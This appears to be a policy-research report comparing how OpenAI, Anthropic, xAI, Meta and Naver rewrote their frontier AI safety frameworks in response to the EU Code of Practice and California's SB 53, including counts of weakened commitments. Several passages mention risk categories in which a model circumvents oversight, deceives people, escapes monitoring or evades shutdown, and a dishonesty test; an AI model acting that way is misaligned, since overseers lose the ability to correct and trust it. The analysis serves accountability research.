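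Anthropic says its compliance framework assesses manipulation, but its July 2026 overview of its risk assessments describes no experiment or measurement specific to that risk. The public evidence that the Code changed how developers test for manipulation therefore comes almost entirely from Google, which was already the best prepared to run such tests.

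## One document for two laws: the compliance frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic published a second safety framework for regulators in December 2025 and kept its original policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI did the same in May 2026 and kept its Preparedness Framework. Since the new documents have to satisfy more than one law, comparing their wording with the Code and SB 53 can show which passages came from each, and which the companies had already written for themselves.

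### Why the companies wrote a second framework

In the post announcing its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic wrote that the document would cover "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where the law differs. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI explained that it keeps the Preparedness Framework separate because that document may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and does not depend on legal computing thresholds.

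The companies also have a legal reason to keep two documents, though neither gave it. SB 53 makes a large developer liable if it breaks its own framework, so a company with only one document risks a penalty if it breaks any ambitious promise in it. A company with two can put what the law requires in one and argue that the other is not a legal commitment. This argument is harder for OpenAI because it wrote that its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details of how it approves deployments.

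Liability cannot be the whole explanation, because Google DeepMind and Microsoft revised their frameworks in 2026 and each still has only one framework. The new laws probably made a second document attractive without making it necessary.

SB 53 explains the publication of Anthropic's document much better than the Code does. When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code, it said the EU's mandatory frameworks "build upon" its Responsible Scaling Policy. It may have sent such a framework to the AI Office soon afterwards. But it did not publish its compliance framework until 19 December, more than four months after the AI Act's duties began and thirteen days before SB 53 took effect.

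### OpenAI's text, passage by passage

OpenAI states that its Frontier Governance Framework is the framework that California's SB 53 requires. It says the same document also serves, in the EU, as the public summary of a separate "Safety & Security Framework" that OpenAI maintains under the Code.

In November 2025, METR released a version of its sample framework marking which passages come from the Code or the AI Act, which from SB 53, and which from neither. OpenAI did not mark its own text this way, so the last column below is an inference from the wording and from what each set of rules requires.

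| Passage in OpenAI's framework | The Code | SB 53 | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | No such figures | Same figures, but serious injuries also count | SB 53 |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model acting autonomously | Not listed | Same list | SB 53 |
| Internal use, where a model may circumvent oversight | Within the general risk assessment | A topic the framework must cover | SB 53 |
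| Use of national and international standards and industry best practices | Framework must be state-of-the-art | Developer must describe how it uses them | SB 53 |
| Inability to "direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Nearly the same words | Covers evading control | The Code |
| Risk identification, analysis and acceptance determination | Same steps in the same order | No set procedure | The Code |
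| Conditions under which the justification for accepting a risk may no longer hold | Part of the Model Report | None | The Code |
| Decision every six months on updating the Model Report | Update at least every six months, with exceptions | Report only on new or substantially modified models | The Code |
| "Similarly safe or safer" exception | Same term | None | The Code |
| Systemic risk oversight by OpenAI Ireland's board | Developer must assign this oversight | Developer must describe its internal governance | The Code |
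| Changelog with reasons, published within 30 days | Changelog with reasons, for the AI Office | Reasons published within 30 days | Both, combined |
| Yearly assessment of the framework | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Process for reporting incidents | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Upper capability tiers for CBRN and cyber offence | Requires tiers but leaves their content open | Requires a description of any thresholds | Preparedness Framework |
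| Advice from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Not specified | Not specified | Preparedness Framework |

The first row is the strongest evidence of California's influence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, so the much lower figures in the new document did not come from that framework. OpenAI also uses SB 53's phrase "foreseeable and material" for the risks it covers. Anthropic (2026) used the same phrase when it proposed federal rules that June, and recommended a definition in line with SB 53's. New York adopted the same threshold of 50 people, but its law was not yet in force and OpenAI does not mention it.

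OpenAI did not copy the definition exactly. It refers to more than 50 "fatalities", whereas California also counts the seriously injured. OpenAI gives this threshold only as an example of severe harm, so the difference may have no practical effect.

OpenAI's definition of loss of control combines the two sets of rules. It begins with the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which follows the Code, and ends with SB 53's list of crimes. The definitions of CBRN and cyber risks also follow the Code's wording closely, but both laws cover those subjects and OpenAI had tracked them since 2023. The Code therefore probably changed how OpenAI describes these two risks but not whether it considers them.

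OpenAI's framework also follows the Code's procedure. Under the Code, signatories identify systemic risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and then apply safety and security measures, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) and its companion tables set out. OpenAI's sections are in the same order and use the Code's names for the first three steps, although SB 53 would have let OpenAI describe any procedure it chose.

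### Commitments that apply only in the EU

OpenAI expressly limits several commitments to the EU. It promises to update a Model Report when it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, but only for models "subject to the EU AI Act". The board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU, oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes", while a separate American company is responsible for complying with SB 53. OpenAI also promises a plan to fix any breaches it finds in its yearly assessment, but only under the Code.

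These limits resemble the ones Frankenreiter found in American privacy policies after the GDPR. They are strong evidence that EU law caused the commitments and that, on paper, the commitments have not spread beyond the EU.

In practice, Americans may still benefit. If OpenAI reassesses a model for the AI Office and finds a new danger, it would probably add safeguards everywhere, since it usually sells the same model in both markets. But OpenAI has not promised to do the same for a model it keeps out of Europe.

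The six-monthly review shows another way in which OpenAI adapted the Code. Where the Code normally requires an updated report every six months, OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" it, and then lists three exceptions:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model is "similarly safe or safer", which roughly means that it poses no more risk than one that has already been through a full assessment.

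For the third exception, OpenAI cites the Code's relevant appendix by number. Even if it had cited nothing, this combination of interval and exceptions would be very hard to explain without the Code.

### What OpenAI's public version leaves out

OpenAI's public document lacks some of the Code's most distinctive requirements. It contains no forecast of when a model will reach the next risk tier and does not specify which outside attackers OpenAI's security should be able to withstand. The Code requires outside evaluators, with exceptions, but OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts".

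OpenAI's public framework does little more on outside evaluators than SB 53 requires, which is to disclose the extent of their involvement. The missing passages may be in the fuller framework that OpenAI maintains for the EU, so their absence from the public text is only weak evidence that the Code failed to change OpenAI's practice. But it does mean that the public cannot hold OpenAI to these requirements.

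The criteria for when a model needs stronger safeguards are mostly OpenAI's own. The upper two tiers for CBRN and cyber offence repeat the "High" and "Critical" thresholds of its April 2025 Preparedness Framework almost word for word. The second CBRN tier, for example, covers a model that gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI now calls these thresholds "tiers" and has added a lower one, which brings them closer to the Code's format but does not make OpenAI act earlier.

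The tiers for loss of control are a bigger change. In April 2025 OpenAI tracked AI self-improvement, but not loss of control as a separate category. The 2026 tiers also cover a model's ability to deceive people and escape monitoring, though OpenAI warns that these parts are still exploratory. Both the Code and SB 53 cover models that evade human control, so either could have prompted the change.

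More rows in the table point to the Code than to SB 53, but this does not mean that the EU had more influence. The Code is much more detailed, so there are more points on which a company's framework can match it, and the rows are not independent of one another.

Without the Code, OpenAI would still have had to publish a framework under California's SB 53, but it would probably have had no six-monthly review, no role for the Irish board and no entry on harmful manipulation. Without SB 53, OpenAI would still have needed a framework for the AI Office, but the public would probably have seen less of it.

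### Anthropic's text and its withdrawn versions

Anthropic's compliance framework has gone through four versions in seven months. Zhu reproduces its changelog, which gives a short reason for most of the revisions.

| Version | Date | Main changes | What they point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 December 2025 | First version | SB 53, which took effect 13 days later |
| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | Revised the tiers for all four "systemic risk" categories and added some for harmful manipulation | Anthropic's own threat models; the Code for manipulation |
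| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | Revised the thresholds for automated research and for new chemical and biological weapons; changed terms to match the voluntary policy | Anthropic's own threat models and policy |
| 2 | 24 July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated research again, to match the voluntary policy | Anthropic's own policy |

No entry gives a law as the reason for a change. In June and July, changes to the voluntary policy led to changes in the compliance document. Anthropic issued version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 8 July, and 16 days later it changed the compliance framework's threshold for automated research to match. The threshold concerns AI that can carry out AI research by itself. SB 53 does not list this capability as a catastrophic risk, and the Code covers it only as a possible source of loss of control. Anthropic would very probably have had such a threshold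 without either law.

Cyber offence, by contrast, was a risk that Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy did not manage comprehensively, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* noted in 2025. That December, Anthropic made it a full part of the compliance framework. According to Anthropic's July 2026 overview, the voluntary policy still had no threshold for cyber offence, or for nuclear and radiological weapons, which the compliance framework also covers.

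For harmful manipulation, the same contrast between the two documents was good evidence of the Code's influence, but here it cannot show which law was responsible. The Code and SB 53 both cover cyberattacks and all four kinds of CBRN weapon, so either would have been enough on its own. Anthropic's conduct may also have changed little, because the company says it still studies cybersecurity risks that fall outside its voluntary policy's thresholds.

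Section 7.1 of the current version combines requirements from the two laws. Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update. Zhu traces the deadline and the justification to SB 53 and treats the changelog as going one step beyond the statute. He also notes that the Code requires a changelog stating how and why a framework changed. Anthropic's changelog is therefore probably meant to comply with EU law. OpenAI's framework contains the same combination of requirements.

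Some of Anthropic's compliance framework comes from older company policy. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised detailed security audits, including tests by "industry-renowned" outside experts. It removed that passage in February 2026. Zhu found the closest remaining equivalent in the compliance framework, which says that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. This promise is shorter and vaguer, but it is in the document that Anthropic uses to comply with SB 53, so breaking it could lead to a penalty.

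Nobody can check most of this history against the texts, because Anthropic had withdrawn versions 1, 1.1 and 1.2 from the portal that hosts the framework by the time Zhu collected the documents. A reader can see that Anthropic revised its threshold for biological weapons in June, for example, but not whether the threshold became stricter or looser. The missing first version matters most for attribution because it would show what Anthropic considered necessary just before SB 53 took effect. Comparing it with later versions could reveal which EU requirements Anthropic added afterwards.

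SB 53 requires a developer to publish a modified framework and explain the change, but Zhu points out that neither SB 53 nor the Code requires an account of every changed commitment. Anthropic's voluntary policy has a better public record of changes than its legally required framework. All the old versions of the policy are public, and for five of the eight revisions Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit.

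### Signs that the companies shared a model

The two compliance frameworks have similar layouts. Both put their risk tiers in Section 2.4, security in Section 3 and the rules for updates in Section 7.1. Following the Code's order would produce some of this similarity but would not determine the exact section numbers.

Anthropic's changelog entry for March 2026 refers to Section 2.4, so the tiers were probably in that section almost three months before OpenAI published. OpenAI may have used Anthropic's document as a model, or both may have worked from another outline. The sample framework in METR (2025) has many of the same headings, including one for updates to Model Reports, but its November version puts the changelog in Section 8.3.

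If OpenAI did follow Anthropic, some passages in its framework that look like direct responses to a law may instead have come from Anthropic's framework. The law would still matter, since Anthropic was also writing for regulators, but the two frameworks would not be independent evidence of how companies respond to the same rules.

### Different explanations for different audiences

Anthropic has described both sets of rules as building on existing practice. In July 2025 it presented the Code's frameworks as building on its own policy, and in December it wrote that SB 53 was "formalizing achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". But the new cyber and manipulation categories suggest that the rules changed at least what the company writes down.

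The December post does not mention the EU. Anthropic used the post to ask for a federal transparency law, and its best argument was that American companies could already meet such a standard. Crediting European rules would not have helped its case. In July 2025 Anthropic was addressing European officials and customers, so it praised the Code and listed European uses of its technology.

Anthropic also repeated its argument that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Having two documents limits this effect, because the law binds Anthropic only to the compliance framework. The company can still change its voluntary policy, and it loosened that policy two months later.

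OpenAI adapted its explanation even more visibly. When it published the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) said the document explained how the company's practices align with "emerging legal requirements", and named both California's law and the Code. Two months later, on 31 July 2026, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (OpenAI, 2026) used almost the same sentence but left out California. The framework had not changed, but this post was for Europeans and appeared two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

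In that post OpenAI says it has strengthened its approach "in line with the EU framework", which sounds like an acknowledgement of EU influence. But most of the safety work it cites is older than the Code, including the Preparedness Framework, system cards and a network of outside testers, and OpenAI says it has been doing much of this "for years". The clearest example of a later change to safety governance is the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had attributed to both laws in May.

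The post credits EU rules more directly on a separate subject, the labelling of AI-generated content. OpenAI says it is extending its labelling to more kinds of content, including text, "consistent with" its commitments under another EU code. This is more useful than the general praise because it connects a particular rule to a particular change.

These posts are weak evidence of what caused the companies' practices. Each company cited the law its audience cared about and also claimed to have been acting responsibly all along. The frameworks are more reliable, because regulators can compare them with what the companies do. OpenAI has much less reason to please an audience when it writes in its framework that a duty applies only under the Code.

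### Why OpenAI published in May

SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework since 1 January 2026, but OpenAI published this one on 28 May. Its announcement does not explain the date.

OpenAI most likely relied on the Preparedness Framework in the meantime. It was already public, and Zhu's archive contains no other OpenAI framework from those five months. But it did not fit SB 53 well, because a policy limited to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths does not obviously cover an incident that kills 60 people. OpenAI may have written a new document partly to close that gap.

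The EU's enforcement date is another possible reason. OpenAI published 147 days after SB 53 took effect and 66 days before the Commission could begin imposing fines. OpenAI also promised to assess its framework at least every 12 months, counting from the date each set of rules took effect. If it counts the EU period from August 2025, when the AI Act's model duties began, the first EU assessment was due in August 2026 and the first Californian one in January 2027.

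This evidence is suggestive at best, since the Commission's new powers did not create a new duty to publish. Competitors may also have influenced the timing, since Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind had all published new or revised frameworks since December and OpenAI was late by comparison. OpenAI may also have needed several months to write one document that satisfied both sets of rules.

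The publication date may reveal little about when OpenAI changed its practices. The company has sold new models in Europe since August 2025, so it may have given the AI Office its fuller framework long before it published the summary in May. If so, OpenAI could have been following its EU procedures for most of a year before the public learned of them.

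## xAI and Meta: a partial signatory and a refuser

xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of the Code. That chapter contains the Code's rules on safety frameworks, so xAI made the same commitments about frameworks as a full signatory. If signing changed frameworks, xAI's should have moved towards the Code more than Meta's did. Their 2026 revisions only partly fit this prediction. xAI adopted the Code's categories and procedure but dropped its own numerical limits, while Meta adopted some of the Code's tests without signing.

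### xAI's three revisions

xAI, which develops the Grok models, published two drafts of its framework in February 2025 and has revised it three times since. Each revision came close to a date on which a law took effect or became enforceable. The last column gives Zhu's counts of material changes.

| Revision | Nearest legal date | Gap | Material changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | 2 August 2025: AI Act model duties begin | 18 days after | 34 (17 weakened or removed, 10 strengthened, 7 added) |
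| 30 December 2025 | 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect | 2 days before | 9 (1 weakened, 3 strengthened, 5 added) |
| 30 June 2026 | 2 August 2026: Commission can enforce the duties | 33 days before | 44 (24 weakened or removed, 10 strengthened, 10 added) |

The case for EU influence is weakest for the August 2025 revision of xAI's framework. xAI had just signed the chapter, and this was the first version it did not call a draft, but the Seoul commitments had called for a framework by February. The company was also facing criticism. In July, Fortune's *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4* (2025) reported that its newest model had come out without a safety report. On one point, the revision moved away from the Code, which requires outside evaluators, with exceptions: Zhu found that xAI weakened its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

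California's SB 53 almost certainly prompted the December revision. xAI changed the title from "Risk Management Framework" to "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", close to the law's term "frontier AI framework". xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) states that it complies with SB 53 and reproduces the law's definition of catastrophic risk in a footnote. It does not mention the EU, although the AI Act's duties had applied for five months. But the revision made only nine material changes, so SB 53 changed how xAI presented its framework much more than what the company promised.

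Six months later, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) instead cited the Code's Safety and Security chapter in its footnotes as the source of its terminology and its choice of four main risks, which now include harmful manipulation. xAI analyses each risk in the Code's five parts, in the same order: information that does not depend on the model, evaluations, risk modelling, risk estimates and monitoring after release. It also promises a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences should withstand, which is another requirement distinctive of the Code.

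The June text does not name California's SB 53. It also omits the December version's definition of catastrophic risk, its statement that employees could report breaches anonymously, and its review of risks such as oversight evasion before a model's wide internal use. SB 53 still applied to xAI, and it requires a framework to cover internal use. xAI replaced that law's language with another law's in its public framework, though it may deal with SB 53's duties in other documents.

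Some of the new material is thin. xAI has a subsection on how it addresses each of CBRN, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but none on manipulation. It defines manipulation in terms of people misusing a model to cause large-scale harm, which is closer to Google DeepMind's category than to the Code's. xAI probably listed the risk because of the Code, but it may have imitated Google DeepMind in describing it.

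### The limits that disappeared

In December, xAI had two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI had removed both limits by June. It now applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria", with a margin of security, and proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable.

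xAI's public framework uses the Code's term "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and refers to risk tiers, but it does not state the criteria or define the tiers. The Code calls for measurable tiers, so it gave xAI no reason to remove the numbers. The company may have moved them to the copy it sends to the AI Office.

Liability under SB 53 is another possible explanation, because violations are easiest to detect when a company has promised a numerical limit. However, xAI kept both limits in the version it wrote for SB 53, so this explanation works only if the company became more cautious over the next six months.

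The dishonesty limit was fairly lenient, since a model could have lied in almost half of the tests and still passed. Removing it probably reduced accountability more than safety, because outsiders could have checked a model's score against it.

### How likely the dates are by chance

xAI's revisions look well timed, and a simple calculation shows how surprising that is. Suppose the company had picked three days at random between 21 February 2025, the day after its second draft, and 4 September 2026, 33 days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. That period has 561 days. The days within 33 days of a given legal date number 33 + 1 + 33 = 67, and the three sets do not overlap:

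3 × 67 = 201 days, and 201 / 561 ≈ 36%

The chance that all three revisions would fall on those days is:

(201 / 561)³ ≈ 4.6%

This would be barely significant at the usual 5% level, but the result depends heavily on choices an analyst makes after seeing the dates.

The window is 33 days only because the June revision was 33 days from the nearest date. If the window had been set at 30 days in advance, two of the three revisions would have fallen inside. The 30-day windows cover 183 days, or 33% of the period, so at least two of three random dates would fall inside them about 25% of the time.

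If xAI had revised its framework soon after the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, or just before California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September, an observer could have linked the revision to that event just as plausibly. Adding those two dates, with the same 33-day window, brings the total time covered to 282 days, or half the period. The chance that three randomly timed revisions would all fall within these windows is then about 13%.

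Companies also do not revise their policies on random days. xAI's last two revisions came on 30 December and 30 June, which suggests a half-yearly review. If a company had revised its framework on the last day of every June and December for reasons unrelated to the law, every revision would still have fallen within 33 days of one of the three legal dates. The August revision does not fit that schedule, but it came exactly six months after the draft of 20 February.

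xAI may also have been responding to a competitor. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which also follows the Code's procedure, on 28 May 2026. xAI's June revision came 33 days after that and 33 days before EU enforcement, so its timing is equally consistent with imitation and with a response to the law.

xAI has not helped to settle the question. Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other explanation for any of its revisions, although since January 2026 SB 53 has required large developers to publish a justification for material changes. The laws that xAI cites in its frameworks are therefore much better evidence than the dates. They connect the December revision to California and the June revision to the Code.

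They do not explain why xAI waited until June, eleven months after signing, to use the Code's terms publicly. A plausible reason is that enforcement was approaching, since the Code's requirements had not changed. If so, the legal duty alone had little effect on xAI's public framework, and the prospect of a fine had more.

### What Meta changed

Meta published its second framework on 7 April 2026. Zhu counted 81 material changes, including 57 new commitments, more than in any other revision he traced. Meta strengthened 13 existing commitments and weakened or removed 11.

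In 2025, Meta's rule was "Do not release" for a model that reached its "high" risk threshold and "Stop" for one that reached its "critical" threshold. According to the changelog in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, these rules are now "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with Mitigations".

The difference is smaller in practice than the labels suggest. The old framework also required Meta to reduce a high-risk model's risk to a moderate level, and the new one allows release only if safeguards achieve that. Meta also lowered the thresholds. The main standard used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, and it is now whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one. More models should therefore count as high-risk, but the consequence is less drastic.

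Meta's new rule for critical models is closer to the Code than its old one. Meta can continue development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and the Code likewise lets a signatory proceed if it finds the risks acceptable. Moving towards an EU standard can therefore mean weakening a promise. But other developers also allow themselves to deploy dangerous models if they have enough safeguards, so Meta may simply have dropped a rule that was stricter than its competitors' rules.

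Meta names neither the Code nor SB 53 in its framework. The table compares some of its main provisions with both.

| Provision in Meta's 2026 framework | Best match | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained with at least 10^26 operations count as frontier models, including later fine-tuning | SB 53 | Same figure; the AI Act's threshold is ten times lower |
| Summaries of internal-use risks for "relevant authorities" | SB 53 | The Code has no separate summaries |
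| Anonymous reporting channel for employees | SB 53 | The Code lists whistleblower protections only as examples |
| Physical systems acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | SB 53 | Same phrase in the law's definition of catastrophic risk |
| Published justification for changes to the framework | SB 53 | The Code's changelog goes to the AI Office |
| Framework update if its adequacy or Meta's adherence is "materially undermined" | The Code | Nearly the same words; SB 53 requires only a yearly review |
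| Updated model report when new circumstances alter the risk assessment | The Code | SB 53 requires reports only for new or substantially modified models |
| Loss of control as a risk | Either | Both cover it, but "direct, modify, contain, or shut down" follows the Code's wording |
| "Risk acceptance criteria" | The Code or xAI | xAI used the same phrase in December 2025 |
| Published document on how each model should behave | Neither | Neither requires publication |
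| Numerical limits on honesty and refusals | Neither | Neither sets such figures |

SB 53 very likely caused the provisions on internal use and whistleblowers, which correspond to specific duties in the law. Meta's overlap with the Code is mostly in wording and rules for reviewing documents. Some of the additions go beyond both the law and the Code. For example, Meta's criteria for releasing a model with dangerous biological knowledge include that it refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the questions in one test, and at least 40% when attackers try to get around the safeguards. Meta also gives an illustrative limit on MASK, the honesty test that xAI dropped. That limit, a minimum score of 40%, would be looser than xAI's old one if the score means the share of honest answers.

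The timing of Meta's revision fits a product launch better than either law. The revision came 96 days after SB 53 took effect and 117 days before EU enforcement. A day later, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented the framework together with a safety report on its new model, Muse Spark. The launch probably determined when Meta published, but SB 53 determined some of the content, because it requires a transparency report when a large developer releases a new frontier model.

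### Comparing the signatory with the refuser

xAI moved further than Meta on the features most distinctive of the Code. xAI's June framework has a category for harmful manipulation, an analysis in the Code's five parts and a stated security goal. Meta's framework has none of these. One would expect this difference if signing mattered.

But Meta's omission of manipulation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company's own criteria might have led it to leave manipulation out even if it had signed the Code. Meta includes a risk only if it meets four criteria, one of which is that the harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta acknowledges that this excludes some serious harms that unfold gradually, and a campaign to change public opinion could easily be one of them. It also left nuclear and radiological weapons out of its main categories, although SB 53, which applies to Meta,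 names both.

On several other points, Meta's public framework is closer to the Code than xAI's, although Meta refused to sign the Code and xAI signed part of it. Meta has a changelog listing its main changes, which xAI lacks. Meta also adopted the Code's test for when to reassess a framework, while xAI promises only to review its framework "periodically".

Meta could have got that test in several ways. It has to show the Commission that it complies with the AI Act by other adequate means, and borrowing from the Code is an easy way to do so. It could also have copied Google DeepMind, which had used almost the same sentence in September 2025. Another possible source is METR's sample framework, which draws on the Code and has a section on what should trigger a reassessment. In each case the wording would come directly or indirectly from the Code, even though Meta refused to sign it.

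If a non-signatory makes the same change as signatories, signing was not necessary for that change, but the Code may still have influenced it. A difference-in-differences comparison would show no effect of signing on the reassessment test, because Meta has it too, even though the wording very probably came from the Code. Conversely, the anonymous reporting channel shows that Meta can change a great deal for reasons unrelated to the EU.

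Three problems make Meta a poor stand-in for a developer without EU rules:

- **The AI Act applies to it.** The comparison can therefore reveal only the effect of signing.
- **SB 53 applies to it as well.** The Californian law may have caused changes that Meta shares with signatories, and it may have led Meta to improve its framework enough to hide an effect of the Code on the others.
- **Meta chose to refuse.** Companies that were doing less than the Code required had more reason to refuse, but refusing also gave Meta a reason to show regulators that it takes safety seriously.

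Meta's choice could therefore bias the comparison in either direction.

Broader assessments do not suggest that signing made companies safer. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. Mistral, a full signatory, came last. The index covers much more than frameworks, and a company's rank also depends on its competitors, so the rankings are not a test of the Code. They show that a developer can adopt the Code's language while reviewers rank it lower on safety.

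### Naver and South Korea's AI Basic Act

Naver, the South Korean internet company, is a useful third case because it is much less exposed to EU and Californian law. It replaced its 2024 framework on 7 July 2026, 26 days before EU enforcement began. Under the test applied to xAI, the timing would count as a possible response to the EU, but Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) mentions neither EU nor Californian law.

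It does mention one law, South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Naver gives changes in policy and regulation, including this Act, as one of three reasons for the revision. The other two are commercial. Naver is building AI into its search, shopping and other services, and those services now combine several models. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, reports the same reasons. Naver presented the framework at an AI safety forum in Seoul on 8 July. The forum explains the date better than the Act does, since the Act had already been in force for more than five months.

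The Act helps determine which services get the strictest treatment under Naver's framework. Naver puts services in a "special domain" if they operate in areas that use "High-Impact AI", a category defined in the Act. If such a service could also have a large effect on people, Naver assesses its impact before launch and continues to evaluate it afterwards. But the Act does not explain why Naver reorganised the whole framework around services.

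That reorganisation moved Naver away from the subjects that the Code and SB 53 emphasise. When it announced its first framework, NAVER (2024) named two risks, misuse and "severe disempowerment of the human species". It aimed to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. The new framework is about protecting life and physical safety, protecting economic value and preventing unjust discrimination. It has no separate categories for CBRN weapons, loss of control or manipulation. Zhu also found that Naver had replaced the sixfold trigger.

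South Korea's "High-Impact AI" category resembles the AI Act's class of high-risk systems, so the EU could have influenced Naver indirectly through Korean legislation. Any such influence would have come from the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, not from its duties for general-purpose models or from the Code.

Naver's revision is modest evidence that the industry was not moving towards the Code's procedures on its own. Naver was under less pressure from the EU and California, and when it also rewrote its framework in the summer of 2026, it adopted almost nothing distinctive of either set of rules. But Naver's business is very different from xAI's or Meta's. Naver mainly wants to add AI to its existing services, so it might have chosen a framework about services even if the Code had fully applied to it.

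## Loosened commitments and the pressure of competitors

xAI, Meta and Naver all loosened some commitments in 2026 while adding others. EU rules can explain why a developer adds a risk category, but they rarely explain why it gives up a promise to pause. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each made their competitors' behaviour a possible reason to do less, and Microsoft has cited the law itself.

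### How much loosening there has been

The most detailed record of these changes is *Silent Revision*, which Zhu completed in September 2026. His archive holds 43 framework files from the twelve developers that have published frameworks, plus entries for nine related documents such as the compliance frameworks. Nine of the 43 files are replacements that a developer uploaded without changing the version label. Most of these differ only in spelling or layout, but Meta's March 2025 replacement narrowed the whole framework to exclude models that merely matched the most capable ones.

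Seven developers have revised their frameworks a total of 19 times, and Zhu traced 12 of those revisions. Five of the seven revisions he left out were the Anthropic revisions that have marked-up copies.

For each revision, Zhu looked in the newer version for every commitment in the older one. He recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document, and then searched the newer version for additions. This produced 710 entries. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" was material, for example, but renumbering a section was not. Finally, Zhu asked whether somebody who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that a given commitment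 had changed, and in which direction.

A Claude model from Anthropic helped with the first round of coding. Zhu then checked 244 entries and accepted the other 466 after a sample of 45 led to one correction. Three fresh runs of the model differed from his codes on at least one point in 249 entries, so he re-examined them and had new instances of the model recode them without access to his codes. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries.

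Zhu was the only human coder, and he had also written the coding rules and the hypothesis. Models from one family may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people. The models were also coding their own developer's policy, but there is no obvious sign of bias towards Anthropic, since its revisions were coded as among the most heavily weakened.

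The two additional models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and which way it went, scoring at least 0.92 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. They agreed with Zhu much less on how fully the developer had announced the change, scoring only about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

Developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 (75%) of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially. Fifty-four changes strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, and Zhu counts these as weakenings. Without them, the share is 70%.

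The 75% leaves out new commitments, so it does not show that frameworks became weaker overall. Developers strengthened 76 commitments and added 173, for a total of 249 improvements against 230 losses. Neither total measures safety well, since a promise to pause training counts the same as a detail about audits.

Zhu also found that developers' own accounts did not fully identify 252 of 392 material changes (64%). For 134 of these, the account mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. For the other 118 (30% of the total), it mentioned nothing relevant. The 30% figure is less reliable because it fell from 53% when Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, while the 64% figure fell only from 67%.

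Developers failed to fully identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. They omitted weakenings and strengthenings at similar rates (33% and 30%), but more often described weakenings vaguely.

### Why the before-and-after comparison cannot credit or blame a law

The 392 changes come from eight revisions. xAI's revisions are missing because the company published no account of them.

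| Revision | Date | Material changes | Not fully identified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 79 | 44 | 56% |
| OpenAI, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | 42 | 24 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 32 | 24 | 75% |
| Microsoft, second version | February 2026 | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 86 | 58 | 67% |
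| Meta, second framework | 7 April 2026 | 81 | 54 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 27 | 13 | 48% |
| Naver, version 2.0 | 7 July 2026 | 24 | 17 | 71% |

Zhu compared the revisions before and after 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The share of changes that developers did not fully identify rose from 92 of 153 (60%) to 160 of 239 (67%). He did not make the same comparison for 2 August 2025, when the AI Act's model duties began, but his counts show that the share rose from 68 of 121 (56%) before that date to 184 of 271 (68%) after it.

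The two comparisons differ only in whether they count Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision as "before" or "after", and moving it to "after" increases the apparent rise from about 7 percentage points to about 12. It would be careless to conclude from them that both laws made developers less open and that the EU's had the larger effect.

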